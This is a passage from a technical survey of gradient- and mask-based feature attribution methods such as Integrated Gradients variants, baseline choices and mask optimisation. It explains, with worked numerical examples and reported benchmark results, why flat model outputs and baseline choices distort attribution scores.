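A step that leaves the output unchanged contributes nothing. The contributions always add up to d, so IDGI satisfies completeness with any number of steps. But comparing their sum with the change in output therefore no longer reveals numerical errors.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI gives up linearity, so the scores for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of their separate scores. Because the formula squares the gradients, no feature can get a negative score from a step in which the output rises. For 2x1 − x2 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), IG gives 2 and −1, but IDGI gives 0.8 and 0.2, although setting x2 to 0 would raise the output. The formula also leaves out the displacement, so a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input can get a nonzero score. This helps with black pixels when the baseline is black,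 but the scores no longer divide the change in output among only the features that differ.

When Yang and colleagues applied IDGI to three path methods on eleven classifiers, the insertion score improved every time. For IG on Inception-v3, it rose from 0.348 to 0.478. Singhi and Kumari repeated the study on ten of these classifiers, using partly rewritten code, and mostly confirmed the result. One exception was BlurIG, whose path runs from a blurred image to the sharp one. IDGI slightly lowered its insertion score on three networks, for instance from 0.241 to 0.237 on ResNet50V2. All the networks with exceptions had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, but Singhi and Kumari could not explain why these would matter.

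They also found that IDGI depends more on the number of steps than IG alone does. IDGI in effect replaces each step with a move along the gradient of length d/|g|, where |g| is the size of the gradient. This is a poor approximation when the output changes a lot within one step. On Inception-v3, going from 8 steps to 128 raised the insertion score by 0.224 for IG with IDGI, but by only 0.024 for IG alone. IG with IDGI still scored higher than IG alone at 8 steps.

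The approximation can fail badly for a steep function such as sigmoid(10000(x − 0.505)). With fifty steps, the gradient just before the jump is so small that the formula implies a move of length 5 · 10^17, whereas the real step is 0.02. The score is still correct when there is only one feature, because that feature gets the whole change, but with many features, the gradients just before the jump would determine each feature's share.

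Myana and colleagues replace the squared shares with a softmax of gᵢ²/τ, where the user sets the constant τ. When gradients are small compared with τ, all features get nearly equal shares, so noise on flat stretches has less effect. They report scores that are, on average, about 47 times as stable as the next-best method's. But stability alone is easy to achieve, because as τ grows, every feature's score approaches the same value, whatever the image shows.

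### Choosing a different path

Guided IG (Kapishnikov et al.) changes the path instead of the weights. At each step it computes the gradient and picks the 10% of features with the smallest absolute gradients among those that have not yet reached their final values. It moves only these features towards the input and adds each one's gradient times its movement to its score. This tends to avoid steep slopes that have little to do with the prediction. Completeness still holds, apart from integration error. But each step depends on the gradient from the step before, so the steps for one input must run in sequence.

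The order in which features move along the path can change their scores. For min(x1 + 2x2, 1) from (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG gives x1 one third and x2 two thirds. Guided IG moves x1 first because its gradient is smaller. The output reaches its limit before x2 moves, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

The following table shows the results of these methods on the two modified versions of the classifier. Each cell gives the value for x1, then x2. In the ablation row, a negative value means that the output rises when the feature is set to 0.

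| Method | With the ripple 0.1 · sin(30(x1 − x2)) | With the linear term 3(x1 − x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.40 and 0.60 | 3.5 and −2.5 |
| IG | 3.5 and −2.5 | 3.5 and −2.5 |
| Left IG | 2.1 and −1.2 | 2.1 and −1.2 |
| IDG | 6.3 and 0.3 | 6.3 and 0.3 |
| IDGI | 0.93 and 0.07 | 0.93 and 0.07 |
| Guided IG with very small steps | 0.6 and 0.4 | 3.5 and −2.5 |

Left IG, IDG and IDGI cannot distinguish the two functions because they use only information from the straight path. IDGI removes most of the ripple's effect, but it also hides how strongly x2 lowers the output in the linear version. Guided IG does better here because it leaves the straight path. With the ripple, it moves x2 slightly ahead of x1 until it reaches the bottom of a wave, where the ripple's gradient is zero, and then follows the wave.

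Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well the scores separated pixels inside regions people had marked on each image from pixels outside them, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Inception, Guided IG scored 0.712 and IG 0.655. But on 165 images given to a model that detects diabetic eye disease, Guided IG scored 0.619 and IG 0.833. Forcing the Guided IG path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised its score to 0.863. Without such points, the path can pass through images unlike those the model was trained on.

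Other methods also change the path. A straight path introduces coarse structure and fine detail at the same rate, so *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* introduces the coarse structure first. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several more methods, including one that follows adversarial changes to the image and one that stays close to a learned model of realistic images.

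### Starting from the input

IG² (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) builds its path backwards from the input. It picks a reference image from another class, then changes the input in small steps so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer move closer to those for the reference. The last image becomes the baseline, and IG² integrates the gradient of the output along the path between the baseline and the input. The output falls quickly along this path, so little of it is flat.

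The search starts at the input, where the output may be flat. Using a hidden layer avoids the flat ends of softmax, but if that layer is also flat, the search has no gradient to follow. The user must also choose a reference, and its class affects the scores. Zhuo and Ge found that references from classes similar to the predicted one gave cleaner maps that covered less of the object.

On ImageNet, IG² matched the marked regions better than IG, with 0.805 against 0.536, but much of the gain may come from its baseline. In a test on images of faulty silicon wafers, Zhuo and Ge changed the baseline and the path separately:

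| Path | Baseline | Match with marked faults | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Black image | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Straight | Last image of the IG² search | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| IG² | Last image of the IG² search | 0.849 | 0.898 |

The new baseline accounts for nearly all the improvement in matching the faults, while the new path accounts for most of the improvement in the insertion score.

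*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIGMA, a method that needs no baseline, reference or hidden layer. At each step, SIGMA adds a random pattern of equal positive and negative changes to the image, then tries the opposite pattern. It moves the image in whichever direction lowers the model's confidence, and stops when confidence falls below 1%. It rescales the gradients at each step so that they add up to the drop in confidence, then sums them across steps.

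SIGMA can leave a plateau only if its random changes are large enough. In the two-feature classifier, raising both features by 0.5 from (1, 1) gives an output of 1, and lowering both by 0.5 gives 0.5, so the search has a clear direction. With changes of 0.1, the outputs differ by only 0.0000001, so the search barely moves. Henry and colleagues report that sizes from 0.01 to 0.5 worked well on images.

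The rescaling can also amplify noise. If a step has gradients of 3.001 and −3, their sum is 0.001. For a drop in confidence of 0.01, the formula multiplies both by 10 and gives 30.01 and −30. The final images also still look like the original object to people, though the model no longer recognises it. The scores therefore explain how certain small changes fool the model, which may differ from how it recognises the object.

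SIGMA's gains are mixed. Henry and colleagues revealed pixels of 1,000 ImageNet photographs in order of their scores and measured how fast the model's confidence recovered. On Inception-v3, SIGMA scored 0.60, compared with 0.56 for IG and 0.54 for IG². On a Vision Transformer, IG was slightly ahead of SIGMA, with 0.76 against 0.75, and IG² gave no meaningful maps. In 58% of lung scans, SIGMA's highest-scoring pixel lay inside the area radiologists had marked, compared with 94% for IG. In baggage X-rays, SIGMA was ahead, with 58% against 23% for IG.

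### Whether deletion and insertion tests show more faithful scores

A better deletion or insertion score shows that a method ranks pixels more usefully for one way of replacing them, but not that the gradients it removed were noise.

These tests are limited because they use only the order of the scores. With the ripple, IG gives 3.5 and −2.5 while IDGI gives 0.93 and 0.07, but they would get identical results because both rank x1 first. Myana and colleagues point out this limitation. Their method led by an average of only 0.44% on such tests, despite its large gain in stability.

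The deletion ranking also depends on what replaces the pixels, as Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* when they compared over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50. They proved that this can happen even in a linear model. Gradient times input and IG are among the best methods if zeros replace the features, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best if the test adds uniform noise instead.

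Insertion gave steadier rankings, but for a worrying reason. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images very unlike the training data, so methods score well mainly by quickly making such images look normal again. For deletion, 80% of the score came from images closer to the training data.

Many path methods compute gradients on darkened images, and the tests used to evaluate them often use black pixels too. A method that concentrates on the dark part of the path may therefore do well because it predicts how the model responds to darkened images. This information is useful, but it may not necessarily explain the prediction for the original photograph.

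Published comparisons of Guided IG and IG also conflict. On ResNet-101, Walker and colleagues found that Guided IG had a better (lower) deletion score than IG, 0.155 against 0.181. Myana and colleagues used another version of the test and found the opposite, with 0.577 for Guided IG and 0.388 for IG. Guided IG also did worse than IG on their five other networks. The evidence for IDGI is more consistent, since it beat IG on deletion in all six networks.

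*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also notes that the results are sensitive to the test's settings. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a model can reach the same output on a perturbed image through different internal steps. So even a perfect insertion curve would not show that the highlighted pixels drove the original computation.

Tests that avoid deleting pixels also have weaknesses. Regions marked by people show where they see the object, not what the model uses. In Kapishnikov and colleagues' tests on Open Images, a simple edge detector that ignores the model scored 0.606, above IG's 0.557. Kapishnikov and colleagues also computed scores around closed loops of images, where the correct average score is zero for every pixel. On Inception, Guided IG's squared error was about a quarter of IG's. But a method that always returned zero would have no error, so this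 test cannot show whether smaller scores are more informative.

On one benchmark of artificial data, where correct scores are available, Zhuo and Ge measured each method's correlation with exact Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added. IG² reached 0.833 and IG with a zero baseline reached 0.714. A version of IG that keeps the straight path but uses training examples as baselines reached 0.814, so most of the improvement was available without changing the path.

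## Baselines, averages and inputs unlike the training data

Changing only the baseline can greatly alter IG's scores, because IG averages gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the input being explained. Many inputs on that path are unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph blended halfway with random noise. Averaged and masked inputs have the same problem. The gradients at these inputs can be flat, useful or misleading, depending on how the classifier responds to unfamiliar inputs.

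### How classifiers respond to unfamiliar inputs

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that a network's predictions often converge towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. The constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without any input. For a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, that guess is a probability of 0.001 for each. Where the output is nearly constant, its gradient with respect to the input is small.

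Masked images can produce a different default prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking a small part of an image made convolutional networks choose the wrong class, whichever part was masked. The networks seemed to react to the pattern of the mask instead of the visible parts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which the convolutional network ResNet-50 classified a masked photograph of a flatworm as "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether the masked regions were the most important, the least important or random. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them through attention, kept its original prediction or changed it to a reasonable alternative.

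If a network predicts "crossword" for every masked copy of an image, the probability of "flatworm" is low for all of them, and uncovering one more patch may hardly change it. This is a problem for LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many masked copies. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that LIME's explanations became indistinguishable from random ones.

A mask's shape matters as well as its size. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell faster when they removed squares at random than when they removed the most important ones first. They explain that randomly removed squares are scattered and look like a maze or crossword, while the important squares lie next to each other.

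Other classifiers stay confident because enough evidence remains in the image. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite work in which vision transformers kept up to 60% accuracy with 80% of the image blacked out at random. The output could then stay flat at the top of its range along much of a path. But accuracy measures only whether the right class ranked first, so this result does not show that the class's probability stayed level.

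Fixing one kind of flatness can worsen the other. Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, layer masking, runs a convolutional network only on the visible part of an image. At each layer, it fills the cells just inside the mask with the average of their visible neighbours, so that the mask creates no artificial edge. With this method, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy with up to half the image missing. But a network that stays this accurate when regions are missing may also respond less to the loss of any single region.

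### Measured and inferred flatness

These experiments measured outputs, not gradients. A level output doesn't imply small gradients, as the plateaus that Kapishnikov and colleagues examined show.

Some papers on time series infer the problem without measuring it. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) points out that a path from an all-zero baseline scales down the whole series, which can produce inputs unlike any in the training data. It says that gradients there "may not contribute meaningfully", but presents this as a reason for its method, not as an experimental result. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that masked series make a classifier's outputs unreliable, and replaces them with generated series that resemble real ones. However, an unreliable output could be steep in the wrong places rather than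 flat.

### Steep gradients that real data never reveal

Training constrains a model only on inputs like the training data, so its gradients in other directions can be large. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) demonstrates this with two forecasting models. In the data, the second value of each series is always a fixed multiple of the first, x2 = δ · x1. The models are

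f = β · x2

g = β · x2 + γ · (x2 − δ · x1)

The bracket in g is zero for all real data, so the two models give the same forecasts on that data. By the paper's criterion, x1 should therefore score 0 in both. But for g, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave x1 a score of 0.25, and IG and a variant for time series gave it 0.20.

IG can make this error even when every input it samples is realistic. The straight path from (0, 0) to a real input stays on the line x2 = δ · x1, but the derivative with respect to x1 describes a change in x1 while x2 stays fixed, which never happens in the data. The error also doesn't violate completeness. IG gives x1 a score of −γδ · x1 and adds the opposite amount to the score of x2, so the sum is correct.

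Whether this is an error depends on what the user wants to know. Setting x1 alone to 0 changes the output of g, so ablation agrees with the gradient. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a wider dispute over whether attributions should be true to the model or true to the data.

Avoiding unrealistic inputs can cause the opposite error. FIT and WinIT replace a missing value with one drawn from a learned model of the data. Both correctly gave x1 a score of 0 in g. But they also gave it 0 in a third model, β · x2 + γ · x1, where x1 does affect the forecast. This model was tested on data where x1 only partly determines x2. The gradient methods gave x1 a score of 0.40 to 0.50, while Dynamask, which optimises a mask, gave it only 0.01. These are tiny hand-written models, so the results show that both errors are possible, not how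 common they are.

### What common baselines leave in the input

Each common baseline removes some information and keeps or adds some.

| Baseline | How to make it | What it contains | Features it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Set every feature to 0 | Nothing of the input, though 0 may have its own meaning | Features that are already 0, such as black pixels |
| Mean | Set each feature to its average in the data | A typical value for each feature | Features close to their average |
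| Blur | Average each pixel with its surroundings | Coarse shapes and colours | Smooth areas |
| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random from the valid range | Random texture | Pixels that happen to match their random value |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the input | The input itself, under noise | All features, if the noise never leaves a flat region |
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel to the far end of its range | Much of the original image, roughly inverted | No particular group |
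| Data sample | Take another example from the data | A different, complete example | Features that both examples share |

The last column is mostly due to the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the IG formula, which is zero for any feature that equals its baseline value. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were 0, IG with a zero baseline would give it a score of 0, even though that value would be fatal.

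*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) shows that IG with a blurred baseline fails on images that are already blurred, and attributes this partly to saturation. But the failure is harder to attribute to saturation because blurring a blurred image changes it little, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is small and would shrink the scores even if the gradients were large.

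The model's output for the baseline also needs to differ from its output for the input. Choi and colleagues note that models trained on altered images, such as blurred or recoloured ones, can be at least as confident about a blurred or slightly noisy baseline as about the original image. By completeness, the attribution scores then add up to zero or less. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's score for the baseline is near zero. They add that this check is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image with a score of zero for "elephant". Attributions from such a baseline can contain artefacts of the design.

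### Expected Gradients

A single random baseline leaves accidental gaps wherever it happens to match the input. Averaging over many baselines fills them. Expected Gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced, averages IG over a whole distribution of baselines, usually the training data:

score of feature i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

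The average runs over random baselines x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. In practice, each sample uses one baseline and one position, which avoids a full IG calculation for every baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues observed that the method still needs more samples than IG with a single baseline to reach the same accuracy.

Completeness holds in a modified form, in which the scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Their sum is therefore small when most baselines receive the same prediction as the input. Suppose a screening model gives 90% of the people in the baseline set a probability near 1 of being healthy, and the rest a probability near 0. For a person it also gives a probability near 1, the scores add up to only about 0.1, whatever evidence the model used.

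The two-feature classifier makes the effect easy to see at the input (1, 1):

| Baselines | Average output at the baselines | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.000000002 | 0.5 |
| One at (0, 0) and nine at (0.8, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian noise around the input, σ = 0.2 | 0.9996 | 0.0002 |

In the second row, nine of the ten baselines lie in the same flat region as the input and contribute almost nothing. Using the log-odds as the output would raise each feature's score in that row to 5.6. In the last row, the noise rarely moves a baseline out of the flat region. Sturmfels and colleagues show that Expected Gradients with a Gaussian baseline closely resembles SmoothGrad with gradients multiplied by the input. Both methods have the same weakness in wide flat regions.

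A single feature's scores can also cancel across baselines. With the log-odds as the output, the baseline (0, 1) gives x1 a score of 20 and the baseline (2, 1) gives it −20, so the average is 0. In any linear model, a feature's Expected Gradients score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average over the baselines. A feature whose value equals that average therefore scores 0, however strongly the model depends on it. Examining the scores for each baseline before averaging them reveals the cancellation.

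One way to keep the total large is to choose baselines from a contrasting class. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from ordinary background collisions. An all-zero baseline makes little sense for such data, because some measurements can never be zero and an angle of zero is a specific direction, not missing information. Bardhan and colleagues instead used about 200 background collisions as baselines and averaged the IG scores, so that the scores reflect what distinguishes the new particle's collisions from ordinary ones.

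Bardhan and colleagues then retrained the network on only the highest-scoring features. With fewer than about 15 features, accuracy was higher when the features were chosen with the background baselines than with the zero baseline. This suggests that the background baselines rank features more usefully, but a retrained network may use features differently from the original. Removing features from the original network gave no clear pattern, which they attribute mainly to overlapping information among its many features.

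*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes Expected Gradients for treating all baselines as equally relevant to every input, and proposes weighting the baselines differently for each input. If the weights add up to 1, the scores sum to F(x) minus the weighted average of the model's outputs on the baselines. Giving more weight to baselines whose predictions differ from F(x) can therefore increase the total, but it also changes the difference that the scores explain.

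### Averaging the scores or averaging the inputs

Expected Gradients averages the scores from different baselines. Averaging the baselines into one mean input and running IG once takes less compute, but it can give very different scores. For example, with baselines (0, 0) and (1.6, 1.6) for the two-feature classifier, IG gives each feature 0.5 from the first and almost 0 from the second, where the probability is also close to 1. The average score is 0.25. The mean baseline, (0.8, 0.8), is in the flat region, and IG from there gives each feature only 0.000003.

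The results differ because the output at an average input is not the average of the outputs. Here the classifier gives one baseline a probability near 0 and the other a probability near 1, which average to 0.5, but it gives the mean of the two baselines a probability of 0.999994. The two procedures agree only in special cases, such as linear models. With images, averaging many different photographs also produces a grey blur, which may be less like the classifier's training data than any of the photographs.

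### Unlearned baselines

Choi and colleagues build a separate baseline for each image and model. Their method, UNI, works in three steps:

1. It makes a copy of the model and moves the copy's weights a small step in the direction that most increases the loss on the image. The copy has then partly "unlearned" the image.
2. It changes the image by a fixed total amount, so that the original model's output for the changed image approaches the copy's output for the original image.
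3. It runs IG on the original model, with the changed image as the baseline.

This search can still work when the softmax is flat. Step 1 rescales the gradient to a fixed length, which works unless rounding has made the gradient exactly zero. In step 2, the gradient with respect to each logit is the difference between the two models' probabilities, which is large if the copy has become much less confident. Flat hidden layers are still a problem because they make the gradient with respect to the image near zero, so the change keeps roughly its arbitrary starting direction.

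Choi and colleagues tested whether the model's confidence rises steadily along the path. Across six image classifiers, the average rank correlation between position and confidence ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 for UNI and from 0.28 to 0.88 for IG. Rank correlation ignores the size of the rise, so a path on which confidence rose steadily from 0.9990 to 0.9999 would score 1. The test therefore does not show that UNI's paths leave the flat region.

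The baseline also comes from a search for a limited change that lowers the model's confidence. This search can produce a baseline that still contains the object but to which the model no longer responds, a problem Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. Choi and colleagues report that their baselines can erase or cover the important features, which would reduce this risk.

### Partly masked paths for time series

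TIMING, the method of Jang and colleagues, keeps the inputs on the path closer to real data by leaving parts of the series unchanged. For each point on the path, it draws a random mask that leaves some segments as they are and scales the rest to between zero and their actual values. A feature's score is its average IG contribution over the masks that scale it.

TIMING does not satisfy completeness, and the input values it holds fixed can create new flat stretches. Both problems appear with Shrikumar and colleagues' capped sum, which rises with x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1. At (1, 1), IG from a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature 0.5. If a mask holds x2 at 1, the output stays at 1 however x1 changes, so x1 scores 0. If half the masks hold the other feature at 1, each feature scores 0.25 on average, and the two scores add up to only half of the change in output.

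In their main test, Jang and colleagues removed points from a series one at a time, starting with the largest scores regardless of sign, and added up the sizes of the resulting changes in output. On hospital records from the MIMIC-III dataset, when zeros replaced the first 50 points, TIMING scored 0.366 and IG 0.342, each with a standard error of 0.021. Keeping random single points instead of segments gave up to 0.354. When averages replaced the removed values, TIMING's lead over IG was smaller, with scores of 0.177 and 0.172.

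Across six real datasets, TIMING's gain over the best other method ranged from 1.0% to 109.8% when points were replaced with zeros. It was less successful at recovering known important points in artificial data. On one artificial dataset, its area under the recall curve was 0.434, compared with 0.851 for the mask method ContraLSP. These results support using partly masked paths to predict the effect of removing points, but they don't show whether the gain comes from avoiding unfamiliar inputs.

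### A trained state of absence

A model can also learn during training what a missing feature looks like. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. Its training replaces random tokens with a special mask token and teaches the model to recover the originals. The mask token therefore comes to represent "no information at this position". To explain an output, Madsen and colleagues run IG from the mask token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, to the actual token's embedding.

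Most language models learn only to predict the next token, so they have no learned representation of a missing word. Madsen and colleagues argue that all-zero embeddings and padding are unfamiliar to these models. Sundararajan and colleagues had defended the zero embedding for text, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. Zero can therefore plausibly represent an unimportant word, but not necessarily a missing one.

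The mask token solves the problem only at the baseline end of the path. IG takes most of its gradients at blends of mask and word embeddings, but the model was trained only on whole mask tokens and whole words. This conflicts with Madsen and colleagues' description of the path as made up of states the model was trained on. A model that fills gaps well may also give the same output with a token masked, if the surrounding text makes that token obvious. Madsen and colleagues' four interpretability measures all concern the model's internal concepts, so they do not test these input scores.

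### Whether any baseline is neutral

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that an attribution has no meaning without a baseline, just as a car's speed has none without a reference point. They prefer an all-zero input because both people and models interpret images through pixel values that start from 0. But they show that an object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a completely black image, so they explain only how the outputs for the real image differ from those.

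Other choices carry assumptions too. UNI still requires the user to decide how far to unlearn and how far the image may change, although Choi and colleagues state that it removes every outside assumption except the model's own bias. It also compares the image with a nearby one that lowers the model's confidence, which is one of many possible comparisons. With Expected Gradients, the user chooses a distribution of baselines instead of a single baseline.

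Experiments cannot independently settle which baseline to use, because they also need a way to remove features. Sturmfels and colleagues tested several baselines on 1,000 photographs by removing the highest-scoring pixels. Training images and uniform noise did well as baselines, but a blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. When they removed a box around the centre of each attribution map, all baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores. They did not name a best baseline.

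No baseline is neutral, but some are unsuitable for the question the user wants to answer. A blood sugar of 0 is a poor stand-in for "not measured" if the model treats 0 as an emergency. With typical patients as baselines, an average blood sugar can correctly score near 0, because it does not distinguish this patient from the others. The same score would be a false negative for a doctor who wants to know whether the prediction would change without the measurement.

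## Why optimised masks stay at their starting values

If the model's output is flat at the partly masked inputs used during mask optimisation, the output's gradient with respect to the mask is close to zero. The final scores then reflect where the mask started and how the penalties and the optimiser changed it, rather than which features matter.

### One step of the optimisation

Most mask methods repeat these steps a few hundred times:

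1. Blend each feature with its fill value, the baseline value for that feature, in the proportion that the mask sets.
2. Run the model on the masked input x̃.
3. Compute a loss. In the preservation game it falls as the prediction is kept, and in the deletion game it falls as the prediction collapses.
4. Add a size penalty, which grows with the amount kept or deleted, and often a smoothness penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring mask entries.
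5. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to each mask entry, move the entry a small step against it, and clip the result to between 0 and 1.

The learning rate sets the step length. *Start Smart* (Uendes, Yu and Hoogendoorn, 2025) used a rate of 0.1, with 300 steps for images and 500 for time series.

### How a flat model stops the mask

By the chain rule, the output responds to a small change in the mask entry mᵢ at the rate

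∂F(x̃)/∂mᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x̃)/∂x̃ᵢ.

This product is zero if the feature equals its fill value or if the model is flat at the masked input. In both cases, the prediction loss contributes nothing to the optimiser's update of mᵢ.

In the two-feature classifier, sigmoid(20(x1 + x2 − 1)), the optimised mask depends on the fill value. The table shows the results for the input (1, 1) when both mask entries start at 0.5 and the optimiser maximises the probability without penalties.

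| | Fill value 0.8 | Fill value 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked input at the start | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Log-odds | 16 | 0 |
| Gradient per mask entry | 0.00000045 | 5 |
| Mask entries after 1 step at rate 0.1 | 0.500000045 | 1 |
| Mask entries after 500 steps | 0.50002 | 1 |

With a fill value of 0.8, 500 optimisation steps move the mask by only about 0.00002. At 0.85, the starting log-odds would be 17, and 32-bit rounding would make the gradient exactly zero.

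The model gives (0.8, 0.8) a probability of 0.999994, so both features can be replaced with 0.8, and the smallest sufficient mask is all zeros. The optimiser has not found that mask, and the score of 0.5 does not mean that the features are half important.

A blurred image can cause the same problem as the fill value 0.8. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020) found in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* that the blur in an earlier benchmark did not always reduce the classifier's confidence to zero, so they blurred the images more heavily. Running the model once on the fully masked input shows whether the prediction changes. But a large change does not guarantee a useful gradient halfway between the original and the fully masked input, where the blend may be unlike any training image.

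### What the loss does to the gradient

The slope of the loss scales the mask gradient. The next table gives the size of the gradient per mask entry for five losses at two starting points of the two-feature classifier, the first with the probability p close to 1 and the second with p close to 0.

| Loss based on | Fill value 0.8, mask at 0.5 | Fill value 0, mask at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.00000045 | 0.00000004 |
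| log p | 0.00000045 | 20 |
| log(1 − p) | 4 | 0.00000004 |
| Log-odds | 4 | 20 |
| Squared difference from the original probability | 0.0000000000001 | 0.00000008 |

Using log p helps a preservation game that starts from an empty mask, because p is then low and the loss is steep. It doesn't help when the mask starts where the model is already confident, so a deletion game that starts there needs log(1 − p) or the log-odds instead. None of these losses helps if the hidden layers are flat.

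Squared error makes a flat gradient even smaller. Its slope is twice the difference between the masked and the original prediction, which is tiny when masking has hardly changed the output. If the mask starts with all entries at 1, the difference is exactly zero, so the gradient of the squared error is zero for every model. Uendes and colleagues report that image methods usually start this way, and they used squared error for two of them, ShearletX and WaveletX. With that combination, the first change to the mask has to come from the size penalty.

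### What moves the mask when the model does not

The size penalty λ · Σ mᵢ has the same slope, λ, for every entry, so if the model is flat, the penalty shrinks all entries equally. With a fill value of 0.8, λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, both entries fall by 0.01 per step and reach 0 after 50 steps. With a fill value of 0, they settle at about 0.63, where the model's gradient balances the penalty. A third feature that the classifier ignores would fall to 0 under either fill value.

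The penalty pushes a mask that would have stayed at 0.5 to zero, which looks like a confident finding that the features don't matter. The zeros are correct if the user wants to know which features must stay when the rest are replaced with 0.8, but they are false negatives if the user wants to know what happens when the features are absent.

A smoothness penalty is zero for a uniform mask, so it leaves the mask unchanged. An entropy penalty pushes an entry up to 1 if it starts slightly above 0.5, and down to 0 if it starts slightly below. For a single entry m, the entropy is −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m), and its slope is −log(m/(1 − m)). The slope is zero at m = 0.5, so an entry that starts exactly there does not move.

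Random starting values are risky when the model is flat. An entropy penalty alone would turn starting values of 0.51 and 0.49 into scores of 1 and 0. Even without the penalty, random differences can survive as an apparent ranking. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes how mask methods for graphs start from fixed or random values and, after optimisation, select the k edges with the highest values. These methods always return k edges, even if the optimiser has learned nothing about which edges matter.

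Random differences in starting values can also persist where the gradient is steep. With the fill value 0, the two-feature classifier depends only on m1 + m2, so both mask entries always receive the same gradient. If they start at 0.6 and 0.4 and the steps are small enough to avoid clipping, optimising with a size penalty of 0.1 brings them to about 0.73 and 0.53. These values are an optimal solution, but the order of the two scores comes entirely from the starting values.

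Some methods learn an unrestricted number θ and set m = sigmoid(θ), which keeps the mask between 0 and 1 without clipping. The gradient with respect to θ then has an extra factor m(1 − m), which is 0.25 at m = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at m = 0.99, so masks that start near 0 or 1 change slowly. If the model is flat, 500 steps with the size penalty and learning rate above lower m from 0.5 to about 0.25, but from 0.99 only to 0.989.

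### Large steps from tiny gradients

Plain gradient descent takes tiny steps when gradients are tiny, but Adam, the optimiser that Uendes and colleagues used, can still take much larger ones. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by a running estimate of their typical size plus a small constant, usually 0.00000001. If a gradient keeps its sign and its size is well above that constant, each step is about as long as the learning rate, even when the gradient is tiny.

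With a fill value of 0.8, Adam turns the gradient of 0.00000045 into a first step of almost 0.1. In exact arithmetic, both mask entries reach 1 within seven steps. The steps go in the right direction, because keeping the features raises the probability, but the total rise is only 0.0000001. A user who sees two scores of 1 would think that both features are needed, although the model is almost certain without them.

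Adam also obscures differences in importance. Suppose a third feature raises the log-odds by only 0.01 when present, while each of the first two raises them by 20. With a fill value of 0, the starting gradient is 0.0025 for the third feature and 5 for each of the first two, but Adam's first step is 0.1 for all three.

If the small gradients are noise, the steps have no consistent direction. Methods that draw new random fill values at every step can produce gradients with random signs. At a rate of 0.1, 300 such steps would typically produce a net movement of about 0.1 · √300, or 1.7, which is more than the whole range of the mask.

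A size penalty usually prevents this, because Adam scales the total gradient. A noise gradient of 0.0000001 is negligible next to a penalty of 0.1, so all entries shrink together. Squared error can also make the gradient too small for Adam to enlarge. In the example with the fill value 0.8, the gradient is about 0.0000000000001, far below Adam's constant. As a result, 500 steps move the mask by at most 0.0005.

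### Masks for images

Fong and Vedaldi's method, often called meaningful perturbation, usually searches for a mask that lowers the class score by deleting part of the image, with penalties that keep the mask small and smooth. Qi and colleagues note that this search takes hundreds of steps and can stop at a poor local optimum, a mask that no small change improves. In one of their examples, the mask for a photograph of a yawl covered a person instead of the boat.

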